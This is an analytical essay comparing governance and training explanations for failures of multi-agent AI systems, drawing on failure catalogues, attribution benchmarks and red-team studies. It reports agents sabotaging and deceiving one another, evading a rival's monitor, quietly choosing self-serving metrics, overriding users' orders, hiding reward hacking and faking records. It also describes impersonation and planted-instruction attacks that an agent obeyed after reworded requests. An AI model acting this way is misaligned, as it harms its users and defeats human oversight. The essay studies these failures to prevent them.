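A defender of the training explanation could accept nearly all of this but deny that it applies to well-trained agents. On this view, a well-trained agent takes account of its effect on others. It wouldn't take an eleventh tonne if that lost the fleet two, or leave out the ethical half of a brief when handing on a task. If agents do these things, their training was incomplete, and tests with no other agent present didn't check for the problem. The argument that good agents can make a bad group would then hold only if "well trained" just means behaving well when tested alone.

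This is a good objection, and it holds against most of the experiments. The gap that Shen and colleagues found mostly disappeared with a newer model, and the models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested ranged from gullible to immune in the same harness. The objection also holds against the off-switch theorem if training can produce agents that ask first without calculating whether asking is worthwhile.

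It works less well for the fishery with an unknown number of boats. However much an agent cares about the fleet, it may not know whether its share is 10 tonnes or 5. If every agent refused to fish until it found out, nobody would have any fish.

When agents work for principals whose interests conflict, "take account of others" is no longer a clear instruction. An agent that wins a contract for its principal harms the other bidders, but hardly anyone thinks it should have held back. An agent that wins by deleting a rival's files has clearly gone too far. Other cases are harder to judge, such as buying up the whole supply of a scarce part, where decent people disagree and the law differs from place to place. A developer can train a model to respect a limit once someone has set it. But if every developer sets its own limits, their agents can each behave well by their own standard and still ruin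 one another's work.

In these cases, well-trained agents lack a shared answer to questions such as how many boats there are or who may buy what. They don't necessarily need enforcement, because agents that already want to keep to their share will do so once they know what it is. The penalties are for agents that would exceed their share anyway, such as the ten boats that would have carried on towards the whales.

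## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart?

A record of the conflict between the Rust and Go agents can't show whether the missing lock or the missing habit of asking first mattered more. To find out, somebody would have to run the same job many times, with and without a lock, and with and without agents that ask first.

### Four versions of the same job

Suppose the company makes copies of the server and repeats the job on them. In half of the runs, the agents use the original model, and in the rest they use the same model after extra training alongside other agents that taught it to ask before deleting unfamiliar work. Half the runs with each model also have a lock that lets only one agent install software, though an agent with administrator rights can sometimes get around it. The orders, tools, instructions and number of agents stay the same. A run counts as a failure if the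 server is down at the end of the day.

The failure rates in this table are invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | No lock | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 10% |
| Better-trained model | 20% | 2% |

Better training alone lowers the failure rate by 20 points, from a starting rate of 40, and the lock alone lowers it by 30. Together they lower it by 38 points, 12 less than the sum of their separate effects, because either remedy alone would have prevented 12 points of the failures. Those failures happened only because both remedies were missing, so they have no single cause.

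Of the remaining failures, only training would prevent 8 points, only the lock would prevent 18, and neither would prevent 2. These figures assume that neither remedy creates new failures and that no failure needs both. If 3 points of failures needed both, the share that either remedy could prevent on its own would be 15 points, not 12.

A manager might still want to divide the credit between the two remedies. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging each remedy's effect over both possible orders. Training removes 20 points if it comes first and 8 if the lock is already there, for an average of 14. The lock removes 30 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, for an average of 24. The averages add up to 38, the total that the two remedies remove together. But the method splits the 12 shared points evenly because of a convention about fairness, not because of anything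 measured in the agents.

The split also depends on how well each remedy works. With a perfect lock, both failure rates in the right-hand column would be zero, and the same method would attribute 10 points to training and 30 to the lock. But the failures to be explained, those in the top left cell, would be unchanged.

Training lowers the failure rate by 20 points without the lock but by only 8 with it. This is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one remedy depends on whether the other is present. The lock makes training less useful in points but more useful in proportion, since training cuts the failure rate by half without the lock and by four fifths with it. A claim that two remedies reinforce each other therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale. Points are usually the better choice for somebody who wants to know how many failures a remedy will prevent.

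The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 100 runs in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point overlap is about −2 to 26, so the overlap could be due to chance. With 400 runs in each cell, the interval narrows to between 5 and 19.

If missing governance were the only cause, then without a lock the better-trained agents would fail as often as the original ones. If training were the only cause, the lock would make no difference. The invented numbers contradict both claims. They are consistent with the claims that training alone isn't enough and that governance alone isn't enough, because neither remedy alone brings failures down to 2%. But an experiment can only show that the particular training or lock it tested wasn't enough, so a developer could always reply that better training or a better lock would have been.

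### What each explanation predicts

Few people outside the large AI developers can retrain a leading model, so much of the evidence has to come from experiments that change something other than training. The two explanations still predict different results, at least when each is meant to identify the main cause.

| What changes | If missing governance is the main cause | If training is the main cause |
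|---|---|---|
| The model, under the same rules | Failures stay about as common, because any capable agent would run into the same gap. | Failure rates differ widely between models. |
| The rules, with the same model | Failures drop sharply once something enforces the rule. | Agents keep attempting the same things, and failures reappear wherever the rule doesn't reach. |
| The number of agents | Failures are rare with one agent and increase with the number of agents that can affect one another. | One agent alone already shows the tendency, and a larger group gives it more chances to appear. |
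| The mix of developers | Models that work well with their own kind still clash with others until they share a rule. | Failures follow the proportion of badly trained agents, and mistakes that copies of one model share become rarer. |
| One ingredient of training | Removing it changes little. | Removing it reduces the failures, and restoring it brings them back. |

When the rules change, it helps to count attempted violations as well as damage. Suppose a lock meant to stop agents from deleting each other's programs cuts outages from 40% to 10%. If the agents still try to delete programs as often as before, the lock is limiting the damage without changing their disposition. If the attempts fall too, the agents are responding to the rule, perhaps because they have learned that breaking it isn't worthwhile.

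Predictions about how the number of agents affects behavior are less decisive than they seem, because some of a model's dispositions appear only when it interacts with other agents. Shen and colleagues found that groups behaved worse than lone agents, which fits the governance explanation, but most of the gap disappeared with a newer model.

Changing one ingredient of training is the most informative test, because it alters the least. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one is rewarded for finishing a task regardless of what it overwrites. Even then, the ingredients may interact. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that it had become excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the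 flattery. If so, removing any one of them might have stopped it, and, as with the 12 shared points, there would be no good way to say which one was to blame.

### Results that are easy to misread

A remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the failure, and the broader the remedy, the less we learn about the cause from its success. If a human had to approve every command, there would be hardly any conflicts on the server, but there would also be fewer failures of every other kind, whether they came from careless agents, missing rules or bad orders. If a lock that only prevents overwriting stopped the conflicts, that would be better evidence, because the lock doesn't affect most of the other possible causes.

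Replacing a model with a newer one usually changes both its skill and its dispositions. The newer Claude model in Shen and colleagues' experiment may have given more weight to ethics or just been better at passing on complete instructions. An experimenter could separate skill from disposition in the server case by telling each agent that another agent has a conflicting job. If an agent now stops to ask, it probably hadn't worked out the conflict on its own, but if it deletes the program anyway, it has the wrong disposition. More skill doesn't always help. In the retail example, an agent needed some skill to notice that an order of $9,999 needs no approval.

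A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, can also be mistaken for an enforced rule, although it only states norms. Instructions can still have large effects. The warning that protected Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents from strange ideas is one example. Ezell and colleagues describe another from May 2025, when a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. So if an experimenter installs a lock and also adds a paragraph about it to the prompt, any improvement could come from the paragraph. The experiment then needs some runs with the paragraph but no lock, or a full design with eight cells instead of four.

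Specification faults, such as conflicting orders, can be mistaken for problems with governance or training. The managers' orders conflict in every run of the server experiment, but governance and training seem to be the only causes because both the lock and the extra training reduce outages. If a run counted as a failure whenever a manager didn't get the version they had ordered, the failure rate would be 100% in all four cells. Repeating the experiment with orders that don't conflict would test whether the outages depend on the conflict. Any failures that disappeared would have depended on it, but it wouldn't necessarily be their only cause, just as a successful lock doesn't show that missing governance is the only cause.

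Ezell and colleagues run into a similar difficulty with reward functions, which assign the scores that an agent learns from in training. A reward function is part of how a developer builds the agent, but it also expresses what somebody wanted from the task. They recommend filing such a factor under whichever heading best helps to find a remedy, or under both. This is sensible advice for preventing the next incident, but it is less useful for comparing explanations, because what counts as the cause then depends on the choice of remedy.

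### Where an investigation stops

A real accident happens once, under the conditions in a single cell of the table. Investigators have to work backwards from the damage, and researchers who study industrial accidents have known for decades that the "root cause" investigators find depends on where they stop looking.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, wrote in 1990 that an investigation usually stops when the information runs out, when it reaches something familiar and abnormal enough to pass as an explanation, or when it reaches something that somebody knows how to fix. He thought this helped explain why so many investigations end by blaming an operator, since it is easy to establish that a person pressed the wrong button and hard to trace the causes back through the person's mind. An AI model creates the same difficulty. The server's log shows that the Go agent deleted a program,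 but not what in its training made that likely.

Two investigators could trace the deletion to different causes and both be accurate at every step. One might trace it to the missing lock, then to the fact that nobody at the company was responsible for agents' permissions. The other might trace it to the agent's habit of finishing regardless of the consequences, then to the rewards that produced that habit and the developer who chose them.

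OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI safety researchers largely treated this and similar incidents as a crisis in alignment, while security practitioners blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Each group stopped looking for causes when it reached the kind it knows how to fix. The essay argues that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. That may well be right, but it supports a claim about how to fix the problem, and the safety researchers could accept it and still believe that misalignment was the cause.

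In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults, harmless separately, will sometimes combine in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads too fast for people to intervene. He considered such accidents inevitable, doubted that they have a root cause worth finding, and warned that safety devices can add to the complexity that produces them. If multi-agent systems are like this, neither better governance nor better training would prevent every failure. A monitor that is an AI agent, for instance, would be one more part that can interact with the rest.

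Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is more hopeful. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) discusses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as touchdown, so it shut off the engines. The signal was normal, and the software responded to it as its specification required. Leveson concludes that safety depends on enforcing constraints on how the parts of a system behave together.

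Leveson's theory is compatible with both explanations, although it sounds like the governance one. Her idea of enforcement includes design, management and operator training as well as an enforcement layer, so retraining a model to ask before deleting would also count. Almost any failure can be described as a constraint that nobody enforced, so the theory is useful for deciding where to look for causes but of little use for testing which explanation is right.

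### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Some researchers have tried to automate the narrower task of identifying, from the log of a failed run, which agent made the decisive error and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 such logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had given wrong answers to questions requiring tools such as a web browser. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest one counts.

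This was difficult even for people. Three experts spent a combined 84 hours on the logs, and each was initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. They then debated the answers until they agreed.

Language models had much more trouble. Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, which was best at naming the agent at fault when it received the whole log at once. It was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for guessing. On logs of around 100 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero. Two models built for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, weren't consistently better. The methods were more useful across many logs from one system, where all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the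 one most often at fault.

These models are now old, and the methods have since improved. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have a model map which steps depended on which others, then consider whether correcting a suspect step would have changed the outcome. Across six models, they report step accuracy up to 8.27% higher than the best earlier methods on the same logs. But a language model judges what would have happened, and nobody reruns the agents to check. Much of the progress is also based on very little data. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reported in February that, to its authors' knowledge, Who&When was the only public benchmark of its kind.

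Later benchmarks differ on whether each failure has one right answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores each prediction against one responsible agent and one decisive step, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also looks for a single earliest mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps the judgements of several annotators, who may reasonably disagree because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. Keeping several judgements seems closer to the truth, given how often Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure.

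Even perfect accuracy in identifying the agent and step at fault wouldn't settle whether governance or training caused the failure, because a missing lock could never be the answer. On the server, the decisive error would presumably be the Go agent's first deletion. If the Rust agent had arrived second, it would have deleted a stranger's program and been blamed instead, although the models and the rules would have been the same. Naming the Go agent doesn't support the training explanation either, because the log doesn't show whether its training, its prompt or its manager's order made the deletion likely. The MAST catalogue of failed runs sorts mistakes into types, which gives a fuller description but leaves the same question open.

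Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Two agents acting at the same time can cause harm that neither action would have caused alone, and there may then be no earliest mistake to find.

A log would be much more useful if investigators could restart the run from just before the error. They could then apply the four-cell experiment to a real accident. They would add a lock, or give the same decision to a better-trained model, and repeat each version enough times to estimate how often it still failed.

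### The records an investigation needs

To restart a run, investigators need the original model, its harness and the state of its tools at the time. Outsiders rarely have any of these. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack even the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

Ezell and colleagues base their framework partly on the way aviation investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's management. For AI agents, the immediate cause is a cognitive error, such as misreading a request. Contextual and system factors contribute to that error. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent received, while system factors come from how people built the agent. To test these possibilities,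 Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools.

These categories don't match the governance and training explanations. System factors include training data and learning methods, but also system prompts and the code that connects a model to its tools (the harness). Excessive permissions, a typical governance gap, count as a contextual factor. To compare the explanations, an investigator would need separate records of the training and the harness, and a history of who could change what and when.

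A model's chain of thought can also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Strongly penalising a model for thinking about reward hacking could lead it to hide the behaviour. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence unless investigators also know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning.

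The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, reinforced the misbehaviour. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These would directly test the predictions in the last row of the table. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

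The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much narrower. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by three researchers, who reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how effective the safeguards were, so they could not fully test either explanation. It did let them ask whether the nature of the test the agents were taking had contributed to the behaviour, which could at least reveal a specification fault.

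The researchers couldn't query the main model either, or restart its runs, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. METR estimates that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they had used to coordinate. The agents had also faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. There was so much material that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, whose judgement they describe as often unreliable. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calling this analysis "very credulous" because the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed it.

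In its own report, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. METR's researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

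## What do records of failed multi-agent runs show?

Most failures that outsiders can study are far more ordinary than the attack on Hugging Face. For example, an agent repeats a step it has already done, or approves another agent's program without running it. Researchers have collected thousands of logs of such runs, and supporters of the governance explanation often cite them.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known collection of logs from multi-agent runs. It contains 1,642 traces, or full logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks. A framework is ready-made software for running several agents together. In one called ChatDev, agents play the chief executive, programmers and testers of a small software company. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general errands.

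### The MAST catalogue

Expert annotators read about 150 traces without preset categories, noted what had gone wrong in each, and sorted their notes into types. The result was MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. "Misalignment" here means that agents fail to coordinate, not that any of them has bad goals.

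The annotators compared labels and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1, a language model, then labelled a larger set of logs, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.77. So different readers can reliably recognise the same failure in a log, but not necessarily its cause.

One failure mode in the system design group is disobeying the task specification. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game, in which players guess a new five-letter word each day, and got a program with a short, fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, ChatDev produced a fixed list again, along with some new errors. A vague request is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Cemri and colleagues blame the way ChatDev's agents divide the work of interpreting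 a request, but a model that follows instructions poorly would have failed in the same way.

In the inter-agent group, an agent may withhold information that another needs. A supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account but supplied the wrong kind of username. The phone agent had read that the username should be a phone number and didn't mention this. The supervisor never asked, and it gave up after several failed attempts. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats would prevent such failures, because these agents could already write to each other in plain English. Although people cite their paper more often than any other against the training explanation, they suggest that models may need targeted training to work out what other agents need to know.

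The third group includes incomplete verification. ChatDev wrote a chess program, and its verifying agent checked that the code compiled but didn't test whether the program followed the rules of chess. A harness could have required a test game before accepting the program, though a more conscientious agent would have played one without being required to.

### Changing the model and changing the design

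Cemri and colleagues also compared different models in the same framework. In MetaGPT, another simulated software company, GPT-4o had fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of programming task. Both models ran in the same design, so the label "system design issue" can't mean that the design alone caused the failure. When the model was kept the same and the framework changed, MetaGPT had fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but more in verification, probably because ChatDev has separate stages for reviewing and testing code.

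They then tried two kinds of repair, rewriting the agents' prompts to clarify their roles and changing the structure of the group. In AG2, a framework they used for mathematics problems, the new structure let only a verifying agent end the conversation. In ChatDev, the agents had to keep revising until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved the work or they reached the round limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

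| Framework and task | Original | Clearer roles | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |
| ChatDev, whole programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, short coding exercises | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |

The new structures are the closest thing here to enforced rules, since an agent couldn't end the job just because it thought the work was finished. They helped most on whole programs, where success rose by 15.6 percentage points without any retraining. That is decent evidence that design matters, but the percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the gain may be only five programs. With the better structure, about three in five programs still failed.

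In the AG2 results, the benefit of the new structure may depend on the model. The structure added 4.6 points with GPT-4o but less than one point with GPT-4, which may not have been skilled enough to benefit from a verifier. The results varied by one or two points between repetitions, so part of this difference could be chance.

### Where the 79% comes from

A popular claim is that 79% of multi-agent failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the model. The number comes from an analysis of 210 traces, in which 41.8% of the failure labels belonged to the first MAST group (specification) and 36.9% to the second (coordination). In the full set of 1,642 traces, the shares are 44.2% and 32.3%, a total of 76.5%.

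The difference between 79% and 76.5% hardly matters. The phrase "rather than from the model" is a more serious problem, because MAST has no group for failures of the model. The remaining labels are in the verification group. MAST's percentages therefore can't show what share of failures the model caused. They also count labels, and one run can have several, so 79% isn't a share of failed runs either.

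Earlier versions of the paper called the first group "specification issues", which suggests that somebody gave the agents a bad task. But the group includes agents that disobeyed a good specification. In the full set, 11.8% of labels were for disobeying the task and 1.5% for disobeying a role. Another 15.7% were for needlessly repeating a step, and 13.2%, from the second group, were for acting against the agent's own stated reasoning. These four modes make up 42.2 of the 76.5 points, and all of them could be weaknesses of the model. But the model may not be responsible for all 42.2 points, since a harness that drops old messages can make a capable model repeat itself.

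Even a simple failure, such as a format error, can be hard to classify. *MASLab* (2025), a codebase for comparing many multi-agent methods under the same conditions, analyzes a framework called AgentVerse running on a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. More than half of the failures on two sets of questions occurred because the model wrote its output in the wrong format. In one step, for example, it had to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a particular way. Such a run fails before the agents can cooperate. A better model would have followed the format, but a less strict harness might also have accepted the list as written.

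Cemri and colleagues make a more careful claim than the popular one. They deliberately looked for failures that better design could fix, and they include model limitations among the possible causes. They only conjecture that better models won't be enough. Later papers make firmer claims. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports as a finding that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", and uses it to argue for redundancy and voting instead of better individual agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the older percentages and describes everything in the catalogue as "design-time failures". Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, write that systems often fail "due to specification ambiguity and inter-agent misalignment", which treats two of the catalogue's labels as causes.

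The MAST catalogue also mostly covers poor performance, such as forgetting the conversation, drifting off the task and stopping too early. None of its failure modes covers price-fixing, sabotage or evading a monitor, and a group that finished its task by sabotaging someone else's could count as a success. MAST is useful for getting agents to write working software, but it offers much less support for claims about what makes agents dangerous to one another.

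### How discussions go wrong

A newer catalogue comes somewhat closer to identifying causes because it includes comparisons in which only one thing changes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) examines debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reconsider. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, from medical questions to coding, and built their catalogue from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

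Some form of failure to recover or correct appeared in 94.9% of these debates, but this is nearly true by definition, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct it. When Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it how they ended, it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in sticking with a wrong interpretation of the question, which happened in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Cemri and colleagues likewise found MAST errors in runs that succeeded. An error in the log of a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the error caused the failure.

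The discussions did more good than harm overall. Pitre and colleagues found that the initial majority was right in about 39% of debates and the final answer in about 56%. On ethical questions, however, the share of right answers fell from about 71% to 62%. Across all tasks, the group also suppressed a correct minority more often (13.5% of debates) than it adopted the minority's answer (5.8%). Combining agents can thus improve or worsen their answers, even with the same kind of procedure.

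Pitre and colleagues looked for causes by testing set-ups that differed in only one respect on the same questions. Letting agents look up documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on overall failures. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and a hierarchy made groups change their minds less often but did not reduce failures. Qwen-14B failed more often than a GPT model on general-knowledge questions, but premature agreement and ignored corrections were about as common with either model, however the researchers organised the team.

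The biggest improvement thus came from giving the agents facts they lacked, as a list of boats would have done in the fishery. The null results for roles and hierarchy are some evidence against reorganisation as a remedy, but weaker evidence against enforcement, because giving an agent a job title adds no penalty for ignoring a correction. The study covers only discussions, mostly among small and medium-sized open models, so its results may not apply to agents that share a server. Pitre and colleagues warn against treating their labels as "single ground-truth causal explanations".

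Both catalogues leave gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with a coordination layer, describes three failures, one of which fits no single MAST mode. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues still described the question of why agent systems depart from their intended course as a "critical research gap".

### Twenty researchers and six agents

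The runs in these catalogues contain no attackers. But in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging. Four of the six agents, including Ash, Flux and Jarvis, ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account and access to a Discord server. It could run any command on its own machine and rewrite its own instructions.

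These permissions were broad. OpenClaw's security advice is not to let untrusted people message an agent directly, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow it. They wanted to find out what could go wrong, so they didn't estimate how often it would. Most of their eleven main cases involve one agent and one or more people, with no second agent playing an important part.

In the simplest case, the agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. An identity check wouldn't have been enough, because he hadn't claimed to be the owner. A permission that opened the mailbox only for the owner would have stopped it, but would also have kept the assistant from discussing its owner's mail with anyone else.

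Different training might also have helped. The agents refused some requests, but they seem to have judged them by whether they looked dangerous, not by whether the person had any right to make them. When a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although they ran on the same model and had the same owner. Doug later warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira promised to stop complying. Good practices can therefore pass between agents too, although Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the promise in Mira's memory.

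In another case a researcher impersonated Ash's owner. Ash noticed the first attempt because the account's permanent identifier didn't match the owner's. In a new private conversation, with no record of that attempt, Ash accepted the impostor, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. This is the strongest case for an identity check. If the harness had compared the identifier before allowing such commands, Ash's judgement wouldn't have mattered. Training could have made Ash check every time, as it already had once, but it is odd to rely on a model for a comparison that ordinary software can make perfectly.

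The third case does involve several agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules for running the chat server, kept in a document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time at first, but complied each time after the researcher reworded the instructions. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also sent the rules to another agent without being told to.

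Identity checks would have helped only if they had covered who wrote a document as well as who sent a message. Permissions would have helped more, for example by requiring Ash to get its owner's approval before adopting new standing instructions or removing anyone. More sceptical training would presumably have led to more refusals, but Ash had already refused many times and the researcher tried again. The case complicates the view that agents mainly need rules, because Ash had rules and enforced them but had none about who could write them. The evidence that the danger spread is fairly weak, since Shapira and colleagues describe Ash sharing the document but no harm done by the agent that received it.

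Nobody repeated these cases with tighter permissions or a differently trained model, so the verdicts on what would have prevented them are informed guesses.

### Engineering gaps and limits of the models

Shapira and colleagues divide the failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different kind of agent. They admit that the boundary is blurred. A clear engineering gap appeared when a researcher pressured the agent Ash to leave the server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but the harness kept prompting it to answer whenever somebody new wrote. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail if it had no way to stop replying.

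They think the main fundamental limit is that a language model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's email and the contents of a document as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are orders. They conclude that planted instructions are a structural problem and that no model can reliably verify who is instructing it. They add that the agents lack a clear idea of whom they serve and often can't tell when a task is beyond their ability.

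This is a limit of the models, but it doesn't straightforwardly support the training explanation, because training can't remove it if Shapira and colleagues are right. Training can evidently reduce the damage, since in one of the failed attacks an agent rejected more than 14 variations on a fake claim of authority. Shapira and colleagues also go too far when they count the impersonation of Ash's owner among the fundamental failures. A model may never be able to verify an identity from text alone, but the chat platform had already verified the account, and the harness could have used that information. The rules document is a harder problem because most useful documents contain some requests. A harness can record who edited a document, but somebody still has to decide which of the editor's requests an agent should follow.

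## Do the failures disappear when the models are trained differently?

The simplest test of the training explanation is to give the same multi-agent job to different models. GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of this kind. They tried it with 15 language models. In each run, five copies of one model shared a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. Most of the models used up the resource, and even the best one kept it going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs.

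The rules were the same for every model, so the differences came from the models. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most groups collapsed because the agents failed to work out how their catches would later affect everyone, so they lacked skill more than goodwill. Groups lasted longer when a prompt told the agents to consider what would happen if everybody took as much as they did. But those models are more than two years old, and the best recent comparisons come from other tests.

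### Three agents on one server

The story of the Rust and Go agents simplified an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, which compared several Claude models. These come in lines such as Sonnet, Opus and the more capable Mythos, and higher numbers mark newer versions. Each run used three agents, all copies of the same model, and the third language was TypeScript. As in the story, the agents had conflicting orders and didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

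All the models soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and retaliated. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it running.

How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes alongside the code, removed their malware, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

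Every model had the same power to lock out the others, and no rule stopped any of them from using it. Mythos 5 agents nearly always settled their fights without a lock, so a missing lock can't be the whole explanation for fights that lasted four hours. This is strong evidence against the claim that missing governance is the only cause, at least for this failure.

But the 98% measures only how the fights ended, not how often they started. Anthropic reports that Mythos agents often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, so the better model shortened the conflict without reliably preventing it. Anthropic also reports that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a company's real server, the lockout might do its damage well before the agents make peace.

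Some of the Mythos 5 truces are also odd. In several episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. A Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the jobs their users had set. This saved the server, and Rust may have been the right choice. But the fault was in the orders, and the people who gave them had no say in which orders the agents dropped. Anthropic wants agents that can make important decisions alone but can also tell when to leave one to a human, and it treats the tension between these aims as an open question.

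### Building a game together

Agents on a shared project can also get in each other's way even when their orders don't conflict. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a discussion forum and one shared store of code. To change the code, an agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that must be compatible with the other agents' changes before it can be added.

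In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their work while also editing one another's files. A company that tracked only merged changes would have concluded that Opus 4.8 agents had learned to cooperate, though they had mostly learned to work separately.

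Anthropic also tried telling the agents which teams to form, and tried making one agent the chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference, which matches what Shen and colleagues found when they reorganised their simulated consultancies. But nothing enforced Anthropic's instructions, so the result doesn't show that the choice of model matters more than enforcement does. Better coordination also didn't produce a better game. With every model, the games had baffling interfaces and ran at a speed that didn't suit human players.

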